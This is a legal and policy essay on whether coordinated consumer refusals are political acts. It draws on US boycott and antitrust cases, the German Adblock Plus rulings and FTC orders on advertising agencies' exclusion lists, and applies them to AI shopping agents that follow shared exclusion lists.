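Boycott software makes it easy for many people to refuse to buy from the same firm, but that doesn't establish whether each refusal is a political act. US courts have come close to addressing that question because the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, limits how a state can punish people for a boycott. The amendment restrains governments rather than private companies, so it does not determine which exclusion lists a developer must accept. The cases are still useful because judges had to work out what people were doing when they stopped buying.

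### Seven years in Claiborne County

In March 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, presented local officials with 19 demands. About 500 people had approved them at a meeting of the local NAACP branch, part of a national civil rights organisation. The demands included desegregated schools, Black police officers and jurors, and an end to verbal abuse by the police. The residents soon added a demand that all stores employ Black clerks and cashiers. They asked for an answer by 1 April. When they did not receive a favourable one, several hundred people met that day and voted unanimously to boycott the area's white merchants.

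According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, "store watchers" then stood outside the shops and identified Black customers who went in. Speakers read the names aloud at NAACP meetings, and a local paper, the Black Times, published them.

The boycott's targets changed over time, as the entries on an exclusion list might. In February 1967, the month Port Gibson hired its first Black policeman, the organisers lifted the boycott for a number of merchants. In April 1969, a young Black man was shot and killed during an encounter with two police officers. Charles Evers, the NAACP's field secretary in Mississippi, demanded that the town dismiss its whole police force. The town refused, and the boycott again covered every white merchant. Each shopper still had to hear about these changes and decide whether to follow them.

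One buyer, Mississippi Action for Progress, was more like a shopping agent because it bought food for young children under a federal programme. At first it alternated between white-owned and Black-owned stores, but in February 1967 its directors told their local representatives to use only Black-owned stores. The organisation bought so much food that the decision had a significant effect. Although a known group of directors had made the decision, the courts disagreed about whether it was the organisation's own choice. The trial judge thought it had joined the boycott willingly, while Mississippi's Supreme Court considered it a victim.

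### When organisers and participants had to pay

Seventeen merchants sued in October 1969. The trial judge found that twelve of them had lost $944,699 in earnings and goodwill between 1966 and 1972. Legal fees and penalties brought the total to $1,250,699, and the judge made 130 defendants, including the national NAACP, each liable for all of it.

Some people had used violence to enforce the boycott. In the four clearest incidents, attackers fired at two houses, threw a brick through a windscreen and damaged a flower garden. None of the four victims stopped shopping at white-owned stores. Mississippi's Supreme Court nevertheless held that the defendants had agreed to use force and threats, and that this made the entire boycott unlawful. It dismissed the claims against 38 defendants, upheld the liability of the others and ordered the damages recalculated.

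The US Supreme Court reversed this decision, holding that states have broad power to regulate economic activity but no comparable power to prohibit a peaceful political boycott. The merchants could recover only losses that unlawful conduct had directly caused. The trial judge had found no violence after 1966, so violence was a poor explanation for sales lost in 1972.

The ruling also limited who could owe damages. People who used or threatened violence were liable for the harm they caused. Belonging to a group with violent members made someone liable only if the group itself had unlawful goals and that person specifically intended to further them. Attending the weekly NAACP meetings therefore did not make anyone liable, and neither did standing outside a shop and writing down names, even though publishing the names put pressure on people to join the boycott.

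Evers was a harder case, because he had warned people who used the "racist stores" that "we're gonna break your damn neck". The Court gave three grounds on which an organiser could be liable for other people's unlawful acts:

- The organiser authorised, directed or later approved specific acts.
- The organiser's speeches were likely to incite lawless action, and such action followed within a reasonable time.
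- The speeches were evidence that the organiser had separately given instructions to use violence or threats.

The Court found too little evidence for any of these. The trial judge had identified no violence after the 1969 speeches, and nothing apart from the speeches suggested that Evers had ordered violence. The national NAACP could be liable if Evers had acted within his actual or apparent authority, or if it had known of unlawful acts and specifically approved them, but not merely for failing to disown him.

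If courts treated an exclusion list the same way, a subscriber would not owe the coffee roaster damages merely for following the list, or because another subscriber had threatened the roaster's owner. A list maker who told subscribers to send threats could be liable for the results. The case is a weaker guide to false entries, because the merchants sued over lost trade and intimidation, not false accusations.

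### Refusals that nobody can see

Forty years later, the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court read the Mississippi decision narrowly in *Arkansas Times LP v. Mark Waldrip* (2022). Arkansas required companies with public contracts to certify that they would not boycott Israel. It exempted contracts worth less than $1,000 and companies that charged at least 20% less than the cheapest certified competitor. The Arkansas Times, a newspaper that had contracts with a state college, argued that the certification requirement violated its freedom of speech.

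The Eighth Circuit decided that the Mississippi ruling protected the speeches, marches and pickets that accompanied the boycott, but not the decision to shop elsewhere. It relied on a 2006 Supreme Court case about law schools that kept military recruiters off campus to protest a military policy. Someone who saw no recruiters there might have assumed that the interview rooms were full. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that buying decisions are likewise "invisible to observers unless explained", and so are not expressive in themselves. Judge Kelly dissented because the law's wording could also cover speech, such as putting up signs or encouraging others to boycott.

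A group of First Amendment Scholars (2022) urged the Supreme Court to correct this reading. They argued that people who coordinate their purchases are already expressing a political view, and that the hardship they accept shows a commitment that is hard to convey in words alone. The Claiborne County boycott is evidence for their argument. Evers offered free car rides to other towns so that people could fill prescriptions without using the local drugstores. The marches and pickets would have meant much less if the marchers had kept shopping as usual.

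### Refusals that pay

The Supreme Court had already refused to protect a different kind of boycott in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In Washington, D.C., about 100 private lawyers handled most of the court-appointed work for poor defendants, at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983, about 90% of them refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Within ten days, senior figures in the criminal courts feared the system would collapse. The city council unanimously approved $35 an hour, and the lawyers returned to work.

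The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, treated this as price-fixing. It estimated that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, roughly doubling what it had paid these lawyers in 1982. The Supreme Court agreed that the refusal to work was unlawful, even if the fees had been unreasonably low and higher fees would improve legal defence. The lawyers were free to publicise their cause and lobby the council, but they had agreed as competitors to withhold their services for their own financial benefit.

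The lawyers pointed out that their boycott carried a message. The Supreme Court answered that "every concerted refusal to do business" has an expressive component, so a message alone cannot exempt a boycott from competition law. It distinguished the Claiborne County boycott on the ground that the participants sought equal treatment and no special advantage. That distinction is slightly overstated, since some boycotters would have gained jobs as clerks and cashiers. But they were customers asking shops to stop excluding them from work, while the lawyers were sellers acting together to raise their price.

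A list's subscribers are more like the Mississippi boycotters because they are also customers. The comparison would change if rival roasters wrote the list to take the target firm's business, even though the subscribers might still care about coffee growers.

### What has changed since

The Supreme Court declined to review the Arkansas case in February 2023, so the Eighth Circuit's ruling stood (Albarazi, 2023, *Is Boycotting Israel A Protected Right?*). Other courts have considered laws that penalise companies for boycotting the energy industry. *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026) describes a Texas law that barred state bodies from investing in or contracting with financial firms that boycott fossil fuel companies. A federal judge blocked the law in February 2026 as too vague and too broad, partly because its phrase "any action that is intended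 to penalize" those companies could include advocacy. An Oklahoma court had struck down almost identical wording in October 2024 under the state's constitution.

The Fifth Circuit soon suspended the Texas ruling. Its one-sentence order of 29 May 2026 in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Glenn Hegar* (2026) let the state enforce its law during the appeal. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Judge Ho wrote separately that the law "is about spending, not speech", and the business group's brief was due in July. The disagreement over silent refusals is still open. Even the judge who blocked the Texas law objected partly to its effect on advocacy, which the Eighth Circuit also considers protected.

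A firm that loses customers may also struggle to win a case under competition law. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed the social media company X's claim that advertisers had organised a boycott against it (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026)). The judge held that lost revenue did not by itself show harm from an antitrust violation. MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026) reports that X had also not shown that the alleged boycott helped rival platforms corner the market. The FTC has used orders to restrict exclusion lists at advertising agencies.

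### Three tests of a political act

None of these rulings defines a political act, and a boycott can be political without having constitutional protection. Their reasoning does suggest three tests:

- **Purpose:** the people who refuse want to change public policy or how society treats some of its members.
- **Message:** other people can recognise the refusal as an expression of such a view.
- **Effect:** the refusal changes laws, public institutions or who can take part in public life, whatever anyone intended.

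The tests already give different answers for the court cases.

| Refusal | Purpose | Message | Effect on public life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi boycott | equal rights | clear from the demands, marches and pickets | pressure on officials as well as shops |
| Washington lawyers | mainly higher fees | clear from their petition and publicity | a new law on fees |
| A company quietly avoiding Israeli goods | possibly political | none unless it explains | probably small on its own |

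Suppose a subscriber joined an exclusion list eight months ago because a clothing firm underpaid its workers, and has since forgotten about the list. The list maker adds the roaster for cheating its growers. The next morning, the subscriber's agent orders coffee from another roaster.

This purchase could pass the purpose test. Someone who sets up a monthly donation to a political party still supports the party after forgetting about the payment. But unlike the donor, who chose the party, the subscriber never chose the roaster. The subscriber's original purpose seems to cover the new entry if both concern the treatment of workers, but it would be hard to extend to a roaster listed for its owner's views on a foreign war. If the developer had switched the list on by default, the user might have had no political purpose.

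The Mississippi organisers had to keep renewing support. In April 1969, Evers reminded a crowd that they had voted for the boycott and asked whether they were for it or against it. They were under pressure to agree, since he warned people in the same speech not to be caught in the shops. But the question still made them think about the boycott again, whereas an AI shopping agent can keep applying an exclusion list without prompting a user who has forgotten it to reconsider.

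The silent purchase fails the message test because the chosen roaster sees an ordinary order, the excluded one sees nothing, and the subscriber may not notice either. Prospect, a British magazine, similarly says of ethical shopping in general that "silent refusal often leaves everything as it is".

If the list maker publishes the entry and the number of subscribers, others can understand the fall in orders as a protest, but the message would come mainly from the list maker. The store watchers in Mississippi could at least see people deciding to stay away. A count of 450,000 subscribers would not show how many of them knew about the roaster, let alone objected to it. It also would not show the commitment that the First Amendment Scholars describe, because a user gives up almost nothing when an agent switches coffees.

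By the effect test, refusing to buy one bag of coffee changes nothing, but many lost orders might. The roaster could start paying its growers properly, or close and leave a town without a major employer. Other firms might avoid taking any public position that could put them on a list.

### Political effects without a shared purpose

Many private refusals can have a political effect even if nobody wants it. Suppose a roaster publicly supports a local tax on plastic packaging, and the dispute attracts angry press coverage. Many users have told their agents to "avoid companies with a bad reputation". Some worry about food safety, some about poor customer service, and others copied the instruction from a friend. Their agents run on the same model, which treats the angry coverage as a sign of a bad reputation and drops the roaster.

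The roaster withdraws its support for the tax, and its competitors decide to say nothing about the measure. No user wanted to influence the vote, and no list maker organised a campaign, so the refusals fail the purpose and message tests. The users did not act politically in any ordinary sense, but the combined result of their refusals is political because several companies have left or stayed out of a public debate.

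But the effect test alone would cover too much. If thousands of households switch to cheaper coffee, the roaster may close and the town may lose the same jobs. Few people would call each purchase a political act, even though the economic consequences could become the main issue in the next local election. The effect test seems better at identifying power that someone should have to justify than at judging individual shoppers.

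The answer therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A subscriber's purpose matters most in deciding whether to praise or blame them. The message matters to the roaster and the public, who cannot answer a protest they do not know about. The effect matters in deciding whether the arrangement needs safeguards. Whether a developer should have to provide some of them is a further question.

### Hussain's objection and the case for consumer pressure

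The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued in 2012 that some ethical consumerism is impermissible vigilantism, because people use their private buying power to impose their own view of what society should allow. Hussain distinguishes shopping meant to change society from shopping based on price and quality (Matsuo 2023). His "proto-legislative" account treats the first kind as something like an early stage of lawmaking, so democratic standards apply to it.

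Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises the question of whether, if consumers may pressure companies over animal welfare or carbon emissions, they may also pressure pharmacies. A group opposed to contraception could use an exclusion list to make contraceptives unprofitable to sell, even where voters had chosen to keep them legal. People who had no say in the list would then be unable to find them at their local pharmacy.

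In *Ethical Consumerism*, MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend what they call market vigilantism. They list it with political activism, volunteering and donations as a way people can try to improve the world. Their examples include paying more for fair-trade coffee and threatening to stop buying from a firm that has acted wrongly. Pickard also argues that consumers have broad permission to shop for moral reasons.

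Governments have trouble regulating companies that operate across borders, which is one reason to allow consumer pressure. Matsuo notes that many people expect consumers to fill some of this gap, and defends a restrained form of market vigilantism that gives consumers a larger role than Hussain does. The roaster's growers, for example, may have no vote in the country where the roaster sells its coffee. Claiborne County raises another difficulty for Hussain, because its Black residents were demanding places on juries and in the police. It would have been unfair to tell them to rely on the institutions that excluded them.

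Basing the rules on motives also creates a problem. Fink and Schubert argue in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism* that Hussain's position is incoherent and has counterintuitive consequences. One difficulty is especially clear with shopping agents, because a subscriber who has forgotten the list has no current wish to change society, and a user who wanted only "reputable" firms may never have had one. Democratic standards that depended on motive might not apply to either of them, even if their agents' combined refusals greatly affected public life.

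Hussain's concern applies better to the list maker, who can direct many people's purchases at once. The Mississippi organisers published their demands, gave officials time to respond and held a vote before the boycott began. A list maker that already gave firms notice and published its evidence could also let subscribers vote on contested entries. These steps would make it harder for one group to use the purchases of people who had never considered the case, and they need not limit a person's freedom to avoid a roaster.

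An exclusion list does not fade as human boycotts do, so it could also be made to expire every few months unless subscribers renewed it. The campaign would lose some people who still agreed with it but never answered the renewal request, and the roaster would get their orders back too.

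## Adblock Plus and the defence that the user decided

A developer accused of cutting off a firm's orders would probably answer that its users chose the exclusion list. Eyeo, the Cologne company behind the browser extension Adblock Plus, has made a similar defence in German courts for more than a decade. When publishers complained that the extension hid the advertisements that paid for their websites, Eyeo replied that users are entitled to decide what their browsers display. Eyeo defeated an unfair competition claim with this argument in 2018, but the argument did not settle a later claim that Eyeo had abused its market power.

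### What users install and what comes preset

A news website usually loads its articles from one server and its advertisements from others. Adblock Plus checks the addresses against filter lists and stops the browser from contacting the advertising servers. If an advertisement comes from the same server as the articles, the extension can hide it after it has loaded.

Users decide whether to install Adblock Plus, but they rarely write its lists. In Germany, the extension comes with two blocking lists switched on, EasyList and EasyList Germany, along with a third list that exempts what Eyeo calls acceptable advertising. Exempted advertisements must have no animation or sound and should preferably consist only of text. Larger website operators must also pay Eyeo, usually 30% of what they earn from the exempted advertisements. More than 90% of users keep these default settings, according to *Wettbewerbsbeschränkung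 durch Werbeblocker im Internet* (2019), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Meyer (2016) reported in *Major Ad-Blocker Suffers Defeat Over Business Model* that Adblock Plus had over 100 million active users in June 2016. In court, Eyeo cited more than 9.5 million devices, apparently for Germany alone. Only publishers that showed acceptable advertisements to Adblock Plus users at least 10 million times a month paid the fee.

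The publishers do not seem to have published a total for their losses. A website that would have earned €100 from advertisements gets nothing if Adblock Plus blocks them all and at most €70 if it pays for an exemption. DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* (2018) quotes the head of media law at Axel Springer, the publisher of the newspaper Bild, who called ad blocking "an attack on the heart of the free media". He said that only a few publications could earn enough by charging readers.

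Mistakes in a list also reached everyone who used it. In 2016, a faulty entry hid some articles on one of Springer's websites, along with the advertisements.

### The 2018 ruling on unfair competition

Springer sued Eyeo in 2014 and partly won on appeal in Cologne two years later. The appeal judges allowed the blocking but not the fee. According to IPKat's *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal* (2018), they thought that the number of users gave Eyeo great market power and that advertisers had to pay to reach their customers again. In April 2018, the Federal Court of Justice ruled for Eyeo on both the blocking and the fee.

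Universität Potsdam's *Schwerpunktklausur SPB III* (2020), a law exam with a model answer, quotes the judgment at length. German law forbids companies from deliberately obstructing competitors. The judges first decided that Eyeo was not trying to drive publishers out of business, because Eyeo's own income depended on working websites that carried advertisements.

The judges then held that Eyeo did not interfere directly with the publishers' product, because installing and using the extension was the user's autonomous decision. Springer argued that Eyeo alone controlled the lists and that 99% of users never changed the preset ones. The judges answered that even if this were true, Eyeo would only be supplying a product, and the user would still decide whether to use it.

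The judges still had to decide whether Eyeo had obstructed the publishers indirectly, so they weighed both sides' interests. The publishers could invoke the freedom of the press, while a ban would have seriously restricted Eyeo's freedom to do business. But the publishers could protect themselves by charging for articles or locking out visitors who used a blocker. The presiding judge said that this ability to protect themselves had "played a decisive role", so Eyeo did not win on user choice alone.

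Springer already had software that could shut out visitors who used ad blockers, and it has used detection tools on several of its websites. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, argues in its *Legal Corner* that such tools break EU privacy rules if they inspect a visitor's device without consent. If a court agreed, publishers would lose one of the countermeasures that the 2018 ruling relied on.

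The judges gave user choice less weight when they considered the fee. Eyeo argued that it had no real power over advertisers, because users controlled the settings and could block everything. The judges disagreed, citing the millions of devices running Adblock Plus, Eyeo's contracts with Google, Amazon and Yahoo, and the exemption list that was on by default. They still cleared Eyeo because they thought experienced businesses could weigh the fee like any other cost, so Eyeo had not used its power to prevent an informed decision.

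### The 2019 rulings on market power

Companies in the RTL broadcasting group had also sued Eyeo, and their case reached the court's cartel judges. Cartel law places extra duties on a company that dominates a market, so Eyeo could lose under it for conduct that was fair under the 2018 ruling. The judges first had to decide which market was relevant.

The Munich appeal court had defined the market as access to all internet users in Germany, of whom at most slightly over 20% used Adblock Plus. It compared Eyeo to a discount supermarket with a small share of the grocery trade. A food manufacturer whose products the supermarket does not stock cannot reach the supermarket's regular customers, but this does not make the supermarket dominant.

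In *Werbeblocker III* (October 2019), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected this comparison. A supermarket brings a manufacturer customers, whereas publishers could already reach their readers without Eyeo. Eyeo was selling them a way around an obstacle that its own software had created. The relevant market was therefore access to users behind the blocker. Eyeo dominated that market if publishers had no other commercially sensible way to show those users advertisements, regardless of its share of all internet users.

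This also changed how much the publishers' countermeasures mattered. In 2018, the option of charging readers had counted in Eyeo's favour. The cartel judges considered it irrelevant to defining the market, because a website that charges readers instead of showing advertisements has entered a different business. Locking out people who used a blocker could still count as an alternative, but the Munich court had not established how many of them would then switch the blocker off.

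Without a good alternative, a publisher would rationally pay any fee that left it some of the revenue. Dominance is not unlawful in itself, however, so the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to Munich with several questions about how Eyeo had used its position:

- Do the standards for acceptable advertising plausibly protect users, and does Eyeo apply them consistently?
- Can Eyeo justify a 30% share of revenue, when exempting a website probably costs it very little?
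- Does Eyeo have good reasons for charging some websites and not others?
- Do users have a clear and easy way to exempt a website themselves?

The Munich court had found that users with the necessary computer skills could exempt websites, but the cartel judges thought that a simpler and more prominent option might let publishers win users back without paying Eyeo. They also said that Eyeo's interest in steering advertising and sharing the revenue deserved protection only if doing so served users' legitimate interests, or paid for the software and a reasonable profit.

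In December 2019, the same judges decided a parallel case brought by the ProSiebenSat.1 broadcasting group. They held that Eyeo's exemption contracts did not restrict competition, because the blocking resulted from each user's decision to install the extension. But they presumed that Eyeo dominated the market for exemptions and required it to show that publishers had other options.

These two conclusions are compatible. A user's decision explains why an advertisement disappeared from that user's screen, but not why a publisher must pay Eyeo 30% to bring it back, since no user set the fee. Access to one person with an ad blocker is not worth selling, but Eyeo can sell access to millions of people because its preset lists cover nearly all of them.

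### The copyright claim that reopened in 2025

Springer also sued under copyright law, arguing that the code of its websites is a computer program that Adblock Plus alters without permission. In 2023, the Hamburg appeal court rejected the claim because it thought the extension affected only how the program ran, not the program itself.

In its *Werbeblocker IV* judgment of 31 July 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof set aside that part of the decision, finding the reasoning unclear and partly contradictory. The Hamburg court had described the program as untouched but had also found that the extension blocked and overwrote some commands and directly changed code. It had not addressed Springer's argument about bytecode, an intermediate form of code that a browser translates into instructions for the processor.

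The Federal Court of Justice left open whether ad blocking infringes copyright. The Hamburg court must first determine whether copyright covers this code and whether the extension alters it. It must then consider whether Springer holds the rights and whether Springer's consent or a legal exception permits the change. If Springer succeeds on all these points, the court must still decide whether Eyeo is responsible as a perpetrator or an accomplice. The Hamburg court appears not to have published a decision since.

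eyeo's *German court decision* presents the dispute as one about users' freedom to control their browsers. But that freedom would be a weaker defence if Springer won on the earlier points. In 2018, the judges treated blocking as something users were entitled to do. If it infringed copyright, the user's decision would be the decision to break the law, and Eyeo might have to answer for helping.

The copyright claim has little bearing on exclusion lists, because an agent that skips the coffee roaster does not alter the roaster's website. The question about accomplices probably has little bearing either, since people are generally free to buy coffee elsewhere.

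### Applying the rulings to a shopping agent

None of these judgments is about shopping agents, so the rest of this section is inferred from them. Suppose a developer preset an exclusion list containing the roaster for a million users, and 90% kept the list. If 5% of the other users excluded the roaster independently, about 905,000 agents would avoid it, nearly twice as many as in the earlier example where 45% of users subscribed.

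The 2018 ruling suggests that an unchanged default can count as the user's decision in law, although its moral weight is a separate question. But people install an ad blocker to block advertisements, which the preset lists help them do, while people who install a shopping agent may only want their coffee delivered. The defence would be stronger for a subscriber who chose the exclusion list than for a user who never noticed it.

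Users' ignorance of the lists also helped Eyeo. The RTL companies had accused it of calling for a boycott, which under German law requires an identifiable target. The cartel judges rejected this because the lists covered a vast number of websites and users had no idea whether any particular one was on them. A list maker that named its targets, such as a campaign group telling its subscribers it was adding the roaster, would lose this defence.

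A campaign group might still win. The Munich court weighed everyone's interests and thought that even a boycott call by Eyeo would have been fair. The group might also fall outside unfair competition law, because the relevant rules apply to conduct that promotes a business.

Whether the developer dominated a market could depend on how it made money. A developer that only carried out its users' instructions would sell the roaster nothing, so it would be more like the supermarket. If it handled 5% of coffee orders, it would probably not dominate the coffee trade. If it charged roasters for removal from a list, it would be more like Eyeo. The relevant market could then narrow to access to its own users, and a 5% share of coffee orders would not rule out dominance.

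The roaster would have a reason to pay. Suppose it takes $100,000 a month, including $10,000 from users whose agents now exclude it, and its beans, packing and delivery cost 60% of the price. It would normally keep $4,000 from those users' orders. A 30% fee on the orders would cost $3,000 and leave it $1,000, whereas it would earn nothing from them if it stayed excluded. At a fee above 40%, it would lose money on them. A publisher could rationally pay a much larger share, because showing one more advertisement costs it almost nothing.

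Paid removal would also be harder to justify than Eyeo's fee. Someone who dislikes flashing advertisements may not mind plain text ones, so Eyeo's exemptions can fit what its users want. A subscriber who avoids the roaster because it cheats its growers gains nothing if the roaster pays the developer. The developer would be overriding the subscriber's decision for money, so it could hardly rely on that decision as its defence.

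### Where the comparison breaks down

A publisher can lock out a reader who uses an ad blocker because the reader has come for an article. The roaster has no similar countermeasure, because a subscriber's agent never visits it and needs nothing it could withhold. It could try to persuade subscribers directly, but that is a much weaker defence against the list than a locked page. Publishers' ability to protect themselves was decisive in the 2018 ruling, so the ruling offers a developer of shopping agents less protection than it first appears to.

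In another respect, the subscriber's position is stronger than the ad blocker user's. A reader who blocks advertisements still gets the article but doesn't provide the revenue that pays for it. The cartel judges doubted that a reader's wish for free content deserved protection, although they accepted that people may block advertisements. A subscriber who avoids the roaster takes none of its coffee, and the roaster can sell the same beans to someone else.

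The ad blocker's lists were also not political. They sorted advertisements mainly by how intrusive they were and applied to publishers of every political view. The judges weighed users' interest in being spared a nuisance. Someone who avoids a firm because of how it treats its growers could also invoke freedom of opinion.

German law has protected political boycotts on that ground. The 2018 judgment cites the Lüth ruling of 1958, in which the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a Hamburg official's right to call for a boycott of a film by a director who had made Nazi propaganda. A list maker that publicly accused the roaster could claim similar protection. The developer would have a weaker claim, because its software would carry out the refusals without the developer expressing any opinion of the roaster.

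## The US orders on exclusion lists at advertising agencies

German courts asked whether Eyeo's users had chosen to block advertisements. In the United States, the FTC has distinguished exclusion lists that customers ask for from those that intermediaries supply or pass on. Since September 2025, it has obtained orders against the country's largest advertising agencies, which buy advertising space for other companies. Under these orders, an agency may keep a political exclusion list only for a client who asks for one, and it may not offer that list to other clients.

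The agencies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether they broke the law. The orders do not bind any AI developer, but they seem to be the closest thing to an existing rule on shared exclusion lists. A regulator writing a rule for shopping agents could start from their wording.

### How one list can steer many clients' money

Companies often hire a media-buying agency because they don't know where best to advertise. FTC Chairman Ferguson (2025) says in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that agencies make many of these decisions for their clients and negotiate prices with publishers.

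Much web advertising goes through automated auctions. When someone opens a page, software picks an ad within milliseconds, using settings that the agency or advertiser entered in advance. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group that opposes the FTC's approach, notes that advertisers often don't know where their ads appear. To avoid a site, they have to put it on an exclusion list. An agency can apply the same list to many clients' budgets, much as a developer could apply one list to many users' shopping.

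According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026), six groups handled about $81 billion, or 52%, of the $155 billion that agencies spent on US media in 2023. These "Big Six" were WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic (IPG), Dentsu and Havas. A website that got its advertising from agencies in the same proportions could lose about half of it if all six refused to buy there.

If each dollar were an agent and 52% of dollars followed one list, the correlation under the earlier formula would be 0.52², or about 0.27, compared with 0.2 in the coffee example. The 0.27 figure is an upper limit, because the FTC alleged that the agencies shared a minimum standard, not that they used six identical lists.

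Agencies use "brand safety" to mean avoiding content that could damage almost any advertiser, such as terrorist recruitment. "Brand suitability" covers content that is a problem only for some clients. An airline, for example, may not want to advertise beside a report of a plane crash, while a clothing company may not mind.

### What the FTC alleged

The FTC alleges that the Big Six agreed in 2018 to stop competing on part of this service. That April, they formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their trade association, whose vice president said that on safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". The bureau published a Brand Safety Floor that September, describing content that no advertiser should support. The floor covered piracy and spam, but also "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful" treatment of debated social issues. A separate framework graded content as low, medium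 or high risk and let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept.

The World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in June 2019, with all six agencies as members. GARM adopted a version of the floor and added a misinformation category to it in June 2022. The FTC alleges that GARM's leader had suggested wording for this category so that Breitbart, a conservative news site, would lose advertising revenue.

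Some of the alleged exchanges were directly about exclusion lists. In July 2019, a Publicis executive drafted a plan for agencies to alert one another to content "to avoid and blacklist". In early 2022, IPG told its rivals that it was using NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, to avoid sites with failing scores. Publicis told its rivals that it would advise clients that NewsGuard could help exclude misinformation through Publicis's global exclusion list.

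The FTC argues that the agreement harmed advertisers as well as publishers, because agencies would otherwise have competed to offer cheaper or more precise safety tools, and their clients could have reached more people. The FTC also says that some conservative publishers' advertising sales fell dramatically, but it gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much the floor cost them.

GARM closed in August 2024, during a congressional investigation and after X filed the boycott lawsuit that a judge later dismissed.

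### The Omnicom order, clause by clause

The FTC first acted when Omnicom proposed to buy IPG for $13.5 billion. The merger would leave five large agency groups instead of six, and the FTC argued that fewer rivals would find it easier to collude. It allowed the merger on conditions set out in its *Decision and Order* of 26 September 2025.

The order begins with three grounds on which Omnicom may not steer its clients' advertising:

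- A publisher's political or ideological viewpoint, including views on whether a disputed news report is true.
- Whether a publisher follows journalistic standards set by an outside body.
- A publisher's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

Fraudulent content is an exception, so Omnicom can still keep a list of scam sites. The June 2025 draft order covered only political and ideological viewpoints. The FTC widened the grounds after receiving public comments, including from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster.

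The next clause bars Omnicom from any agreement or practice with a third party that directs clients' spending based on any of the three grounds. Omnicom also may not agree with a third party to refuse a client's request to advertise with a publisher, or to turn clients away, on those grounds. Omnicom and a client may still discuss how to spend that client's budget.

Another clause applies even if Omnicom acts alone. Its media-buying businesses may not use exclusion lists, inclusion lists or ratings based on the three grounds to decide where clients advertise. Omnicom also may not ask an outside group to produce such a list for it.

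The main exception is for a list "developed at the express direction of a particular client", which may use any political criteria the client chooses. But Omnicom may not offer that list to anyone else, including other clients, or knowingly encourage others to do so. As written, this restriction covers every client's list, even one that has nothing to do with politics.

Omnicom must file a compliance report each year for five years, stating how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested on political grounds. The order also requires a monitor for five years, whom Omnicom employs and pays but generally cannot dismiss without the consent of FTC staff. The monitor can take complaints from outsiders, including publishers that suspect a shared list. The order lasts ten years.

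The publisher counts could reveal a sudden concentration of refusals, but not its cause. If one news site appeared on 900 of 1,000 client lists, those clients might each have objected to it, or Omnicom might have given them all the same list.

The FTC would learn more by comparing whole lists. If two clients each picked 50 sites at random from 10,000, their lists would have an average of 0.25 sites in common, so an overlap of 45 would suggest a common source. However, clients do not choose at random, and a notorious site could be on most lists for good reason. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelt web address, would be stronger evidence of copying.

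### What changed in the 2026 cases

On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in a federal court in Texas and filed settlements at the same time. The plaintiffs alleged that the agencies had already colluded, whereas the earlier Omnicom order dealt mainly with the risk of future collusion after a merger. The court approved all three settlements.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) applies to WPP's media-buying business. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) has the same main clauses. Both keep the Omnicom order's monitor, publisher counts and ten-year term, but differ from it in ways that matter for shared lists.

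| Subject | Omnicom order, 2025 | WPP and Dentsu orders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with rival agencies | no separate clause | may not restrict business with a publisher over its news or its political or social commentary |
| Lists that clients may request | lists "developed" at a client's express direction | lists "developed, acquired, or adopted" at a client's express direction |
| Client lists that the agency may not pass on | all of them | those based on the three grounds |

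The words "acquired, or adopted" seem to let a client choose a list that already exists. For example, a clothing company could tell WPP to use NewsGuard's ratings, but WPP could not apply them to every client on its own initiative.

Havas settled a similar case soon afterwards, as MediaPost's *FTC* (2026) reported on 30 June. The FTC said that the Havas order was similar to the others and that Havas was the last of the Big Six to come under one. The court has since approved the order.

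### When matching refusals become an agreement

The 2026 cases rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A group boycott is an agreement, usually among competitors, to refuse to deal with a particular firm. The Washington lawyers who stopped taking cases until their fees rose made such an agreement. American Action Forum's *The FTC's DEI for Conservatives* describes a congressional report that accused GARM of the same offence.

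In a hub-and-spoke agreement, competitors coordinate through another company and do not have to meet. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us, the hub, persuaded several toy makers, the spokes, to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker was reluctant to give up those sales alone and agreed on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had also agreed with one another. Lawyers call this agreement among the spokes the rim.

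Without a rim (an agreement among the agencies themselves), each agency only has a separate arrangement with the same company. Ten agencies might each license NewsGuard's ratings because each considers them accurate. Their refusals would match closely, but that alone would not show that they had agreed on anything. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a plaintiff must offer facts that suggest an agreement even to bring a case, and that parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough.

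One sign of an agreement is that a firm did something it would have had little reason to do alone. The FTC uses this argument against the agencies. An agency that excludes more sites gives its clients a smaller audience, so it could lose clients to a less strict rival. If every large agency applies the same minimum standard, none has to worry about this. The FTC also cites messages in which agency executives discussed a common approach, which is more direct evidence than matching lists.

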